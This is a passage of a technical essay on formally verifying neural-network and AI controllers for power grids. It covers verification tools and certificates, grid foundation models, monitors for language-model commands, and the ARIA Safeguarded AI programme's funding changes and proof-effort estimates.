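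Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that reachset conformance is preserved when engineers connect models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. If each part's model covers every behaviour of that part, the combined model covers every behaviour of the whole system. For ten plants that each come in five versions, engineers could therefore analyse 50 separate models instead of almost 9.8 million combinations. However, the combined model usually allows a wider set of behaviours than a single model of the whole system would need.

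For a feedback loop, the theorem requires a delay, so that each part's input in a time step depends only on what the other parts did in earlier steps. A controller that reads a sensor and then sends a command satisfies this condition. The voltages in a power-flow model or a dynamic simulation do not, because they adjust to one another instantly. In an EMT simulation, long lines provide a natural delay, since an electrical wave takes about 50 microseconds to travel 15 kilometres. Engineers could divide the grid at such lines, but they would have to use EMT simulation, the most detailed and slowest kind of model.

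Statistical guarantees become weaker as engineers combine more parts, because each part adds more adjustable sizes. A hundred plants with five sizes each have 500 in total, so an average coverage of 95% requires 9,999 test runs for every plant. These runs must also resemble what the plant would experience as part of the whole grid, and staged tests of generators are usually too gentle for that.

A contract can also be wrong. The technical specification for certain trains around London required them to keep running for short periods at frequencies down to 48.5 Hz. On 9 August 2019, about 60 of them shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz, and half needed a technician to restart them. A proof that relied on the specification would have been wrong about how these trains would behave.

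### Surrogates and grid foundation models

Detailed simulations are slow, so researchers train neural networks, called surrogate models, to imitate them. A surrogate adds its own error to the simulator's, so a proof needs limits on both. For example, if the surrogate always stays within 0.02 Hz of the simulator, and the simulator always stays within 0.1 Hz of the real grid, the surrogate stays within 0.12 Hz of the real grid.

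The surrogate's distance from the simulator is easier to bound, because engineers can run the simulator under any conditions. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) trains a surrogate and guarantees its largest error by searching for the inputs where that error occurs. The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which becomes much harder as the number of inputs grows, so the method may work only for small problems. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on how far a neural network's answers can violate a grid's operating limits, for grids of up to 793 nodes. These bounds were larger than the worst violations in its tests, so the largest test error is not a safe choice for $W$. Neither method bounds the simulator's distance from the real grid.

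Small errors in predicted voltage can also cause large errors in predicted power. On a line that carries 170 MW for each degree of difference in voltage angle, errors of 0.1° at both ends cancel out if they have the same sign, but make the predicted flow wrong by 34 MW if they have opposite signs. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) concludes that researchers should judge surrogates by the direction of their errors as well as the size. Separate limits on each voltage would not capture whether the errors cancel, and could make the range for the flow very wide.

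A grid foundation model is a neural network trained on many grids in the hope that it will also work on grids outside its training data. *GridSFM* (2026) describes one with 15 million parameters, trained on data from more than 50 grid layouts. In *Generalization Testing of Grid Foundation Models for Power Flow*, Jolotia and Pareek (2026) tested GridSFM and two other models, GENCO and LUMINA, under conditions outside their training data. GENCO solves power flows, while GridSFM and LUMINA solve *optimal* power flow, which means finding the cheapest generator outputs that keep the grid within its limits. Jolotia and Pareek compared all three with the simple linear approximation that many engineers already use.

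The models did well close to their training conditions. After GENCO was trained further on a 118-node grid, its errors in voltage angle there were 7.6 times smaller than those of the linear approximation. With 12 of the lines made five times longer, the two were equally accurate. At ten times the length, GENCO's typical error was 16.3°, more than twice that of the linear approximation. Removing lines increased GENCO's power errors by up to 5.5 times, and adding one increased them by up to 20 times, probably because its training data included grids with missing lines but none with new ones.

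LUMINA doesn't take the electrical properties of the lines as inputs, so it gave the same answers however long the lines became. On the 118-node grid, the power imbalance in its answers also stayed at 136 MW. Engineers can calculate this figure without knowing the correct answer, but an operator watching it would have had no warning that the answers were getting worse. Errors also grew as demand approached the most the grid could supply, which is when a safety proof most needs a reliable error limit. On a 2,000-node grid, LUMINA was 2.5 times as accurate as the linear approximation at normal demand but 16 times worse at the supply limit.

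GridSFM worked better at high demand. A conventional solver could find a valid power flow from GridSFM's answers up to the maximum demand the grid could supply. When demand was 10% above that limit, GridSFM still produced answers, but the solver found no valid power flow for 40% of them. None of the three models outputs an estimate of its error or a warning when it has failed.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* observes that current estimates of a learned model's error are conservative and often assume that the data will not change. It proposes updating the estimates as new data arrives and treating unfamiliar conditions as uncertified. Unfamiliar conditions may be hard to recognise. Jolotia and Pareek tried LUMINA on a new grid that was within the model's training range on all five properties they compared, including size and number of loops. LUMINA's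 errors were 17 times as large as those of the linear approximation.

These models can still be useful if nobody has to trust their answers. *GridSFM* proposes giving the model's answer to a conventional solver as a starting point, and the solver then checks it against the power-flow equations. A bad answer may slow the solver down, but the solver would not accept it as a valid power flow. The check covers only the grid's steady state, so it could not have predicted the sequence of disconnections in August 2019. For that, engineers would need a dynamic model with reliable limits on what each plant might do in the first seconds after a fault.

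## Verifying a neural-network controller against the model

An engineer with a reliable set-valued model still has to show that a particular controller is safe in it. A line of algebra was enough for the hypothetical battery in the first section, because a fixed rule blocked dangerous sales whatever the AI chose. If a neural network controls the equipment without such a rule, the verifier has to work through the network's arithmetic.

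A neural network does a lot of simple arithmetic. In a common design, each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a function called ReLU. ReLU($z$) equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so each neuron is either on or off.

### Bounding the network's output

Suppose a network with two neurons controls batteries that support grid frequency:

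$$u = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.2)$$

Here $x$ is how far the frequency is below 50 Hz, and $u$ is how much the batteries raise it over the next second, both in hertz. As $x$ increases, $u$ rises and then levels off at 0.2 Hz, when the batteries reach full power. So if $x$ is between 0 and 0.5, $u$ is between 0 and 0.2. Nobody can read the output range of a large network off its formula like this, so a verifier has to calculate it.

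The crudest method passes a range through each operation separately. ReLU($x$) lies between 0 and 0.5, and ReLU($x-0.2$) between 0 and 0.3, so $u$ must lie between −0.3 and 0.5. This range is sound but much too wide, because $u$ could reach −0.3 only if $x$ were 0 in the first neuron and 0.5 in the second.

Linear bounds keep track of $x$. If a neuron's input $z$ can be anywhere from a negative number $a$ to a positive number $b$, its output lies between two straight lines:

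$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{b\,(z-a)}{b-a}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

The verifier can choose any $\alpha$ in that range. In the example, the first neuron's input is never negative, so its output is simply $x$. The second has $a=-0.2$ and $b=0.3$, so its output is between $\alpha(x-0.2)$ and $0.6x$. Subtracting gives

$$0.4x \;\le\; u \;\le\; x - \alpha(x - 0.2)$$

The lower bound is never below 0. The upper bound reaches 0.5 if $\alpha$ is 0, but it is exactly 0.2 if $\alpha$ is 1, so a good choice of line gives the true range. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading tool that applies such bounds layer by layer, backwards from the output, and can adjust the slopes to tighten the result. In a deep network, some error usually remains whatever slopes are used.

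*Branch and bound* reduces this error by splitting the inputs into smaller ranges. If the verifier splits the example at $x=0.2$, the second neuron is off in the lower part, where $u=x$, and on in the upper part, where $u=0.2$. Linear bounds are then exact in both parts. Plain intervals still give −0.1 to 0.5 in the upper part, so splitting helps them much less.

The α,β-CROWN tool first searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If it finds none, it calculates bounds for the whole range of inputs, then keeps splitting any part where the bounds are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once. The tool reports the requirement as verified, falsified or, if time runs out, unknown. A controller with an unknown result may still be safe.

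Splitting the inputs works best when there are few of them, because each added input multiplies the number of combinations, as with the ten solar plants. For larger networks, α,β-CROWN can instead split on whether individual neurons are on or off.

*Mixed-integer programming* also considers each neuron's two states, but it describes them exactly. For a neuron with input $z$ and output $y$, it adds a switch $s$ that must be 0 or 1:

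$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le b\,s, \quad y \le z - a(1-s)$$

These conditions force $y$ to be 0 if $s$ is 0, and to equal $z$ if $s$ is 1. An optimisation program then searches for the inputs and switch values that give the largest output. In the example, both values of $s$ give a maximum of 0.2. With 150 neurons that could be on or off, there are up to $1.4 \times 10^{45}$ combinations. A good solver rules out most without trying each one, but it may still take too long.

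### Following the controller and the plant together

A limit on the batteries' response doesn't show that the frequency recovers. The verifier also needs the plant, which here is the grid. Suppose that disturbances lower the frequency by up to 0.1 Hz each second. The shortfall one second later is

$$x' = x - u(x) + w, \qquad 0 \le w \le 0.1$$

If a verifier used the controller's exact range, 0 to 0.2, but treated $x$ and $u$ as unrelated, it would put the next shortfall between −0.2 and 0.6 Hz. After ten seconds, the range would be −2 to 1.5 Hz, which is useless even though the controller works well.

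Linear bounds on the whole expression are much tighter. They show that $x-u$ is between 0 and $0.6x$, so the next shortfall is between 0 and 0.4 Hz. Repeating the calculation lowers the upper limit to 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1 Hz, where it stays. A shortfall between 0 and 0.1 Hz always leads to another in the same range, so the proof covers all later times.

The lower limit of 0 requires $\alpha=0$, but $\alpha=1$ was the best choice for bounding the controller alone. The verifier therefore has to treat the controller and plant as one calculation. α,β-CROWN can do this because it accepts the plant's equations alongside the neural network. A range of model errors can be added as another input, like $w$.

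With several state variables, the shape of the reachable set also matters. The verifiers that Li and colleagues describe use boxes, which give each variable its own range. When two generators swing against each other, their angle and speed trace roughly a circle. If one time step covers an eighth of a swing, the next box has to be 41% wider to contain the rotated one. After a full swing, the box is 16 times as wide, although the real swing hasn't grown.

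Some tools use shapes that can rotate with the system. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists two such tools among its entrants, CORA and NNV, which can also verify a neural network in a loop with the plant it controls. These shapes become more complicated over many steps, so a tool usually has to simplify them, which widens the set again.

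Protection relays are harder to handle because they act suddenly. If each of 20 relays could trip in any of ten time steps, or not at all, there are about $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ possible sequences. The verifier can merge similar cases, but the merged set may be too wide for it to prove anything.

### Learned certificates

Certificates avoid following the system for many steps. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ works like a measure of energy that keeps falling until the system reaches its target state $x^*$. If $g(x)$ is the next state when the controller acts in state $x$, the conditions are

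$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ if } x \ne x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1. For the frequency example without disturbances, $V(x)=x$ is enough. A shortfall of 0.5 Hz falls to 0.3 Hz in one second, a reduction of 40%, and smaller shortfalls fall by a larger percentage. The condition therefore holds with $\kappa = 0.4$.

Li and colleagues give a version for systems with disturbances. In this example, it requires the largest disturbance divided by $\kappa$ to be no more than the permitted shortfall of 0.5 Hz. A disturbance of 0.1 Hz gives 0.25 Hz, which passes. A disturbance of 0.3 Hz gives 0.75 Hz, which correctly fails because the disturbance could turn a shortfall of 0.5 Hz into one of 0.6 Hz.

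The verifier needs to check only one step, but it has to check every state in the region that the certificate covers. Such a region can have a complicated shape, whereas α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. The researchers therefore put a box around the region where $V(x) < \rho$ and ask the tool to prove that every state $x$ in the box meets one of two conditions:

$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad \text{or} \quad \big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \ \text{ and } \ g(x) \text{ is in the box}\big)$$

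A *barrier function* shows that the system stays safe, even if it never settles at a target. In the version that Li and colleagues use, $h$ is positive for safe states and zero at the edge of safety, which is the opposite sign from the first section's barrier function. For a plant with $\dot x = f(x,u)$ and a controller $u=\pi(x)$, the condition is

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, \pi(x)) \;\ge\; -\gamma\, h(x) \quad \text{wherever } h(x) \ge 0$$

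The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The closer the system gets to the edge, the more slowly $h$ is allowed to fall, so $h$ never becomes negative. The battery filter that could use at most a quarter of its remaining margin each minute follows the same principle.

*Supermartingales* deal with random disturbances. Here $V$ is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. From any safe state, its average value may rise by at most $c$ in each step:

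$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x\big] \le V(x) + c$$

The probability of reaching an unsafe state within $n$ steps is then at most $V(x_0) + cn$. Strictly, $V$ is a supermartingale only if $c$ is 0, in which case the bound is $V(x_0)$ for any number of steps.

For example, a cooling controller might keep a hall's air up to 5°C below its limit. Each minute, this margin has a 20% chance of shrinking by half a degree. Otherwise, it grows by half a degree unless it is already 5°C. If $m$ is the margin in half-degree steps, $V = 4^{-m}$ satisfies the condition with $c$ at about 0.0000006. Starting from the full margin, the chance of overheating within a day is at most 0.08%, but the bound for a year is 30%. The bound also depends heavily on the assumed probability. If the chance of shrinking is 25% instead of 20%, the best bound of this form for one day rises to 1.2%.

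People may not be able to write these functions for complicated systems, so researchers train a second neural network to represent $V$ or $h$. They commonly train the controller and certificate together, use a verifier to find states that break the conditions, add those states to the training data and repeat. Li and colleagues warn that the resulting networks can still be hard to verify. They prefer to include the verifier's bounds in the training objective, and report that this made a controller for a simulated drone five times faster to verify. If training fails to find a certificate, the controller may still be safe.

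### Results on power grids

Most published proofs in this area concern neural networks that imitate optimal power flow, the search for the cheapest workable generator outputs. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, used mixed-integer programming to find the worst errors such networks could produce. They tested seven grids with 9 to 300 nodes, using linear power-flow equations and letting every load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Each network had three layers of 50 neurons.

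Averaged over five trained networks, the largest violation of a generator limit in 100,000 sampled cases on the 118-node grid was 149 MW, but the calculated worst case was 998 MW, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. For line limits, the averages were 16 MW and 511 MW. The worst cases were at the edge of the permitted range of loads, where random samples rarely fall. The 99 loads have about $6 \times 10^{29}$ possible combinations of minimum and maximum values. These results support Dalrymple's claim that tests miss dangerous combinations, although the networks had not been used to control a grid.

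When the researchers narrowed the range of loads by 8 percentage points at each end, the worst cases on three of the grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size. Engineers could therefore reduce the worst cases by training a network on a wider range of conditions than they let it handle.

On the 57-node grid, the calculation found that no permitted combination of loads would cause a line violation. However, one shortcut weakens these results. To save time, the researchers fixed the state of every neuron that never switched in the sampled data, which was more than half of them. The calculation could therefore miss an input that switches one of these neurons and causes a larger violation.

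Real power-flow equations make the problem much harder. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, cite an earlier attempt that could not find the worst line violation on a 39-node grid within five hours. They propose replacing both the neurons' on/off choices and the power-flow equations with an approximation that is easier to solve and still gives a sound bound.

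*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* verified networks for grids of up to 793 nodes by using α,β-CROWN and including its bounds in training. For the largest grid, including the bounds in training cut the guaranteed limit on voltage violations from a meaningless 53 times normal voltage to 35% of normal voltage. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 5%, so the true worst case is between 5% and 35%. According to the paper, 35% may be too much for practical use.

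The paper calculates a bound for every type of operating limit, which it describes as verifying all of them for the first time. It proves that some limits always hold, including all line limits on the 57-node grid, but most of its bounds still allow violations. Stopping the calculation after 100 or 300 seconds made some bounds wider than necessary.

The design of the neural network also affected what the researchers could prove. One design predicts the voltage at every node, so the verifier can calculate line flows directly. The other predicts only generator settings and leaves a conventional solver to find the remaining voltages and flows. The verifier cannot analyse that solver, because it repeats its calculation until the answer settles. The proof therefore covers the generator settings, which a simple limiter can keep within range anyway, but not their effects on the grid, including flows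 on ordinary lines, which nobody can set directly.

The annual verification competition independently compares tools. In its power-flow benchmark, the last layers of each network contain the physical equations, and the tools must show that violations of power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltage limits stay within a tolerance. The benchmark covers only small changes around one known pattern of loads, which is much easier to verify than a grid's whole operating range.

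| Source | System | Neural network | What the researchers try to prove | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venzke and colleagues | Grids of 9 to 300 nodes, linear equations | 150 neurons | Worst violation of generator and line limits | About 5 minutes on a laptop, on average |
| *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* | Grids of 57 to 793 nodes, full power-flow equations | 225 to 750 neurons | Limits on voltage, line and generator violations | Stopped after 100 or 300 seconds |
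| Kaulen and colleagues, power flow | Power systems with 22 to 402 inputs | 4,000 to 680,000 parameters | Violations stay within a tolerance near one load pattern | At most 6 hours for the whole benchmark |
| Kaulen and colleagues, drone stability | Simulated drone, 6 inputs | 275 parameters | Stability with the controller acting | At most 6 hours for the whole benchmark |

Only the last row of the table is about a controller acting on a plant over time, and that plant is a small neural network that imitates a drone's motion, not a power system. The proof would not cover the difference between the network and the drone's motion. Another of the competition's benchmarks, on certificates for controllers, has two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Power-flow networks can be larger because the verifier has to check only a single moment in time.

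Verifiers can also give wrong answers. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. It includes a benchmark in which every requirement is false but the counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that reports a proof of one probably has a bug. One entrant, SobolBox, relies on sampling, and its developer acknowledges that its "safe" answers are not sound. An operator would therefore want a second program to check the proof, as Ammann proposes.

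### Stability after a disturbance

Grid engineers have long used energy functions, a type of Lyapunov function, to study whether generators stay synchronised after a fault. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) trains neural networks to represent these functions for many grids. It verifies the functions rigorously on small systems but only tests them on medium-sized ones, because verification there takes too much computation. It argues that success on enough small systems makes a rigorous guarantee for the medium-sized ones "almost assured". This hypothesis is reasonable because the same networks are used for every grid, but it remains unproven.

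Frequency control can be much easier if engineers use the physics of the grid to simplify the problem. Suppose that $\omega_i$ is the frequency deviation at generator $i$, $D_i$ is its natural damping, and $u_i$ is the power that a local battery absorbs. In a simple model with no losses in the lines and constant voltages, the energy $V$ of the swings changes at the rate

$$\dot V = -\sum_i \big( D_i\,\omega_i^2 + \omega_i\, u_i(\omega_i) \big)$$

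This energy can't grow if every battery absorbs power when the frequency is high and supplies it when the frequency is low. The two-neuron controller would behave this way if engineers added a mirrored pair of neurons for high frequency. A verifier can check each battery's controller separately, and each controller has only one input, so the method works for a grid with ten thousand batteries.

The result shows that the batteries won't make the swings grow, but not that the frequency stays above 49.5 Hz. It also assumes that the batteries respond immediately. If a swing repeats once a second and a battery responds half a second late, the battery pushes in the wrong direction and makes the swing larger. A proof for real batteries would need to include the delay, and the check would then no longer reduce to one input per battery.

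### Agents that learn to run a grid

RTE, France's transmission operator, has organised competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants submit software agents that operate a simulated grid. Many of the agents are trained by trial and error. An agent can reconnect lines at substations or change the output of power stations. Overloaded lines eventually disconnect, and a scenario ends early if the grid collapses. Some editions include an opponent that disconnects lines on purpose.

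These agents make decisions over many steps, which is much closer to operating a grid than predicting one set of generator outputs is. But the organisers score them on a finite number of scenarios and do not require proofs, so an agent with a perfect score could still fail every time a particular combination of demand and outages occurs.

Verifying such an agent would be difficult because its actions change the grid's equations. If ten pieces of equipment at a substation can each connect to either of two busbars (the conductors that join them), the substation has 512 possible arrangements. Two such substations have 262,144 combined arrangements. An agent can simulate an action before taking it, but a single simulation covers only the conditions it assumes. A proof would have to cover the action under every condition the model allows.

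### How far this is from a national grid

The largest grid in these results has 793 nodes, while models of a whole interconnection have tens of thousands. The results also apply only when no equipment has failed. On a grid with 1,000 components, accounting for the loss of any one of them would mean checking 1,000 more layouts. If each took five minutes, one computer would need about three and a half days, but 1,000 computers could finish in five minutes. More computers would help with steady flows if the bounds become narrow enough to be useful.

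The gap is much larger for what happens after a fault. The competition's controller benchmarks have at most six inputs. A grid with 1,000 generators has at least 2,000 state variables, since each generator has an angle and a speed, and voltage controls, inverters and relays add more. A region-wide guarantee of this kind therefore requires more than running today's tools for longer.

Proofs about a single site are more realistic. A battery's stored energy is one state variable, and a simple model of a server hall has one temperature. A more detailed cooling model might use the last five readings from each of 20 sensors, or 100 variables in total. That is many more than in the competition's controller benchmarks. But if the model is linear, like the one Lazic and colleagues used, linear bounds represent the plant exactly and only the neural network adds error. Limits on commands are even easier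 to guarantee, because a limiter can enforce them on any number of devices.

### Language models that issue commands

Large language models are much harder to verify with these methods than small controllers. The competition includes two image classifiers that use transformers, the design behind most language models. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, limited them to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each because transformers are hard to verify. Leading language models are millions of times larger.

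Written instructions are another obstacle. A verifier can check every frequency between 49.5 and 50 Hz because the values form a range, but written instructions don't form a range in any useful sense. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows $10^{5000}$ different instructions that are 1,000 words or fragments long. Nobody can write down which of them should lead to which grid commands, so the verifier has no precise requirement to check.

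Engineers can instead verify what the language model is allowed to do. They could require it to write each command in a fixed format, such as "battery 7, export 30 MW for 15 minutes". A monitor like the one in the simplex design could then check each command against the grid model, and a new version of the language model wouldn't need a new proof.

For decisions that leave no time for such a check, the language model could design a small controller in advance. The verifier would check that controller with the methods above before it went into service, and the controller would then make its second-by-second decisions without the language model.

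## Time, labour and access to data

In August 2024, ARIA hoped that by 2028 an operator of a critical physical system would be using AI with a safety guarantee day to day. ARIA's call for proposals described this as a stretch goal and listed real-time balancing of a power grid as a possible application. ARIA has since cancelled the funding that would have turned pilot projects into products. Whether the goal was realistic depends on how long it takes to write the proofs, build the models and obtain the data.

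### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally had three main parts. The first would build software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. The second would develop AI that could use those tools. The third would apply the results to physical systems such as grids, transport networks and drug supply chains. ARIA set aside £5.4 million for about ten pilot projects of 12 to 15 months, in which teams would interview users, find data and draft models by hand or adapt existing ones. It then planned to give two to four teams a further £8.4 million (£8.2 million according to another passage in the funding call) to build a proof of concept and then a product, with AI helping to write the models.

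ARIA funded nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). If the teams shared the whole budget equally, each received £600,000. That could pay a few people for a year or so, but it could not fund a detailed model of a national grid.

One University of Oxford team works on coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. Its *SAGEflex* reports that grid operators have not adopted AI for this purpose because it lacks safety guarantees, which supports the proponents' claim that there is demand for proofs. The team set out to produce test problems of increasing size and a software platform for training controllers, then to connect the platform to ARIA's verification tools. PSAL Oxford lists two main results: a method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the limits of the local network, and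 the work on data centres that support grid frequency. These results are evidence that AI can control such equipment, but their description mentions no safety proof, so they are not evidence that anyone can verify the controllers.

Another team, led by the software company HASH, studied pharmaceutical supply chains. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 industry members, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and is now working with industrial partners. HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, writes in the company's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that he wants its platform to provide probabilistic safety proofs, so the proofs are still an aim. These results are reasonable for pilots, because ARIA had asked the teams for requirements, data and draft models rather than verified controllers.

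ARIA began to change its plan before the pilots had finished. It had offered a single £18 million grant for the machine-learning part of the programme, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but it then cancelled the competition and moved the money to the software tools. Dalrymple explained the cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November. Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants.

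ARIA later dropped the second phase for physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. It let the existing pilots finish and said it might extend a few of them. It again cited the pace of AI progress, and said that high-risk AI had become openly available, which it had thought might not happen. It wanted to concentrate on the area where guarantees were most urgently needed. It has since given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects and is still accepting proposals.

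None of these reasons is that a grid project failed. ARIA stopped paying for the attempt, so if no grid operator is using a verified AI controller by 2028, that will be weak evidence that the idea is infeasible. But the change also means that the programme's supporters don't have the evidence they hoped for from the second phase, which would have tested whether AI could help experts build models of real physical systems and whether anyone would use the result.

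Dalrymple wanted to have an effect sooner and said that feedback is much faster in information technology, which counts against a short timetable for grids. ARIA's cybersecurity call (2026) divides the work into eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a piece of software, one week for hired attackers to try to break it, and one week to choose the next target. Eight weeks of measurements from a cooling plant would not cover both summer and winter, and a grid might have no serious fault in that time.

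Cybersecurity is also less ambitious in one respect. In 2024, ARIA left verified software out of its call because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable. Dalrymple's first idea after the change was a formally verified firewall, which could protect the internet connections that power grids now rely on. The firewall could block an attacker's command to a battery, but it couldn't determine whether a genuine command was safe for the grid.

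Ammann still lists energy among the fields the programme could move into as its tools improve, and she is considering another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that December, so a new grid project would have less than a year unless ARIA extended the programme. The original pilots alone could last 12 to 15 months.

### How long proofs took before AI

Verifying software by hand was slow, even when the programs were small. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) compares eight verified systems.

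| System | What it does | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Runs the core of an operating system | 10,000 | 480,000 | 13 |
| CompCert | Translates programs written in C | 42,000 including proof | Included in code | 3 |
| FSCQ | Stores files | 24,000 including proof | Included in code | Under 5 |
| certiKOS | Runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 1 |
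| RockSalt | Checks untrusted code in a browser | 100 | 10,000 | Under 2 |
| Quark | Browses the web | 5,500 including proof | Included in code | 0.5 |

Only seL4 and CompCert were more than research prototypes. Of the 13 person-years for seL4, two went into designing and writing the program and 11 into proving it correct. The team spent another nine improving its proof tools. The figure in ARIA's cybersecurity call is about 27 person-years, perhaps because of a different way of counting the work.

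One person can verify about 900 lines of code a year at seL4's rate. A runtime monitor of 2,000 lines would take a little over two person-years, which the operator of a large battery or data centre could afford. A control-room system of a million lines would take 1,100 person-years, and probably more, because proof effort has tended to grow faster than program size. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.

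An impressive use of such proofs was HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter in 16 months, with about 80,000 lines of code written to a high standard of assurance. They proved that the software was free of a common class of memory errors and would ignore messages without valid credentials. The team could cover so much code because these properties are much weaker than the full correctness proved for seL4. Hired attackers who had all the source code failed to break in during six weeks of trying.

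In the next phase, the engineers used seL4 to separate critical flight software from an ordinary Linux system, both on the quadcopter and on a Boeing helicopter large enough to carry pilots. Attackers given full control of the Linux part still could not disrupt the flight. This is strong evidence that proofs can protect real machines from software attacks, but much weaker evidence about physical models, because the engineers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and proved how the software would behave, not how the aircraft would respond to a gust of wind.

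Fisher and colleagues advise engineers not to verify existing code. Writing a program and its proof together is easier, because the developers can choose a design that keeps the proof simple. The owner of a new data centre could similarly choose cooling equipment that is easy to model, but a national grid operator has to model whatever equipment other companies have installed over several decades.

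The structure of a system also affects how much work it takes to verify. CompCert translates a program in more than ten steps, so its developer could prove each one correct separately. The parts of seL4 depend heavily on one another, and specifying what the system should do takes many pages. A grid is more like seL4 in this respect, since every generator affects the frequency for all the others.

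### What AI has made faster

AI can now do much of the proof writing. ARIA's cybersecurity call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 tasks, in which language models received a formal specification and had to write a program and a proof that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In Dafny, an automatic solver fills in many of the steps, which probably explains part of the difference. AI models have improved considerably since then, so these figures probably understate what they can do now.

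A small program quickly checks whether each proof is correct, so the AI can try thousands of times. The benchmark tasks are still much smaller than seL4, and *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* treats it as an open question how far AI can extend formal methods to industrial software. But there is good reason to expect AI to greatly reduce the 11 person-years of proof work needed for a system like seL4.

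The benchmark supplies the specification, so it doesn't test whether an AI can write a correct physical model or would notice something missing from one, such as the leakage left out of the battery equation.

The C compiler CompCert had errors that its proof didn't cover. Researchers tested several C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in a part that its developer hadn't verified and in its model of the hardware. After six years of computing time, they had found no case in which the verified part translated a program wrongly. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, the remaining errors will mostly be in models and specifications. Ammann expects this too, and the programme is funding software to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

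AI could also help build grid models, but it gets much less feedback. It can replay a recorded fault in thousands of candidate models and discard those that don't fit the recording. Several may fit equally well, and staged tests usually disturb the grid too little to distinguish them, so engineers may have to wait for another fault to find out which is right.

Most of the AI agents that researchers have built for power systems run analyses on a model, which is easier than checking that the model's settings match the equipment. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes X-GridAgent and GridMind, which turn an engineer's written request into power-flow calculations, outage studies and similar analyses by calling conventional solvers. PowerChain does this kind of work for local distribution networks, using real utility data. These agents can save engineers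 time, but the solvers take the model's settings as given.

*Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) argues that people should define an agent's permissions before it starts work, and warns against treating power-flow results as evidence of stability after a fault. An agent could correct a model until all the steady voltages matched the meters and still leave every solar plant with the wrong voltage threshold.

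A better test would give an agent the equipment records, measurements from one disturbance, and a dynamic model containing deliberate errors. The agent would have to repair the model and then use it to predict a second, unseen disturbance. Researchers could start with simulated grids, where they know the right answer, and then use recordings from real ones. A high score on the real recordings would be much more relevant to guaranteed safe AI than another improvement in writing proofs.

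AI could already help find clerical errors like those in NERC's survey of plant settings, because it could quickly compare all the records and list the discrepancies. But when the records disagree, someone still has to check how the equipment itself is set.

The time needed to collect measurements limits how much time AI can save overall. A project might need six months to collect measurements, six months to build a model and 12 months to write proofs. If AI made the last two tasks ten times faster, the project would take just under eight months instead of 24. Making them a hundred times faster would save only about another month and a half, because the measurements would still take six months.

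HASH disagrees with ARIA's decision to step back from research on AI that builds world models. Vilkinsons writes in the company's account that HASH still considers the question important and is investing in it. HASH sells modelling software, so it has a commercial interest in this view. But if AI companies mainly improve abilities that a computer can score automatically, proof writing is more likely than inverter modelling to improve without special funding.

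### Obtaining models and measurements

Grid operators have good reasons to keep detailed network data confidential. A map that shows which substations are critical would help an attacker, and measurements from homes can reveal when people are away. Companies may also want to keep competitors from learning how they operate a plant. An operator can give a contractor access under a confidentiality agreement, but then outside researchers can't check whether the model is right.

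ARIA anticipated some of these problems. It made access to data one measure of the pilots' progress and let teams mark information that others in the programme could not pass on. It let the teams keep ownership of the models they built, although it asked for permission to use their data in non-commercial research. These terms make companies more willing to take part, but they weaken the argument that many developers can share the cost of one model.

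Verification is also harder when manufacturers supply an inverter model as compiled code. Engineers can run the model and see its output, but a verifier such as α,β-CROWN needs the model's equations to calculate bounds on that output for a range of inputs.

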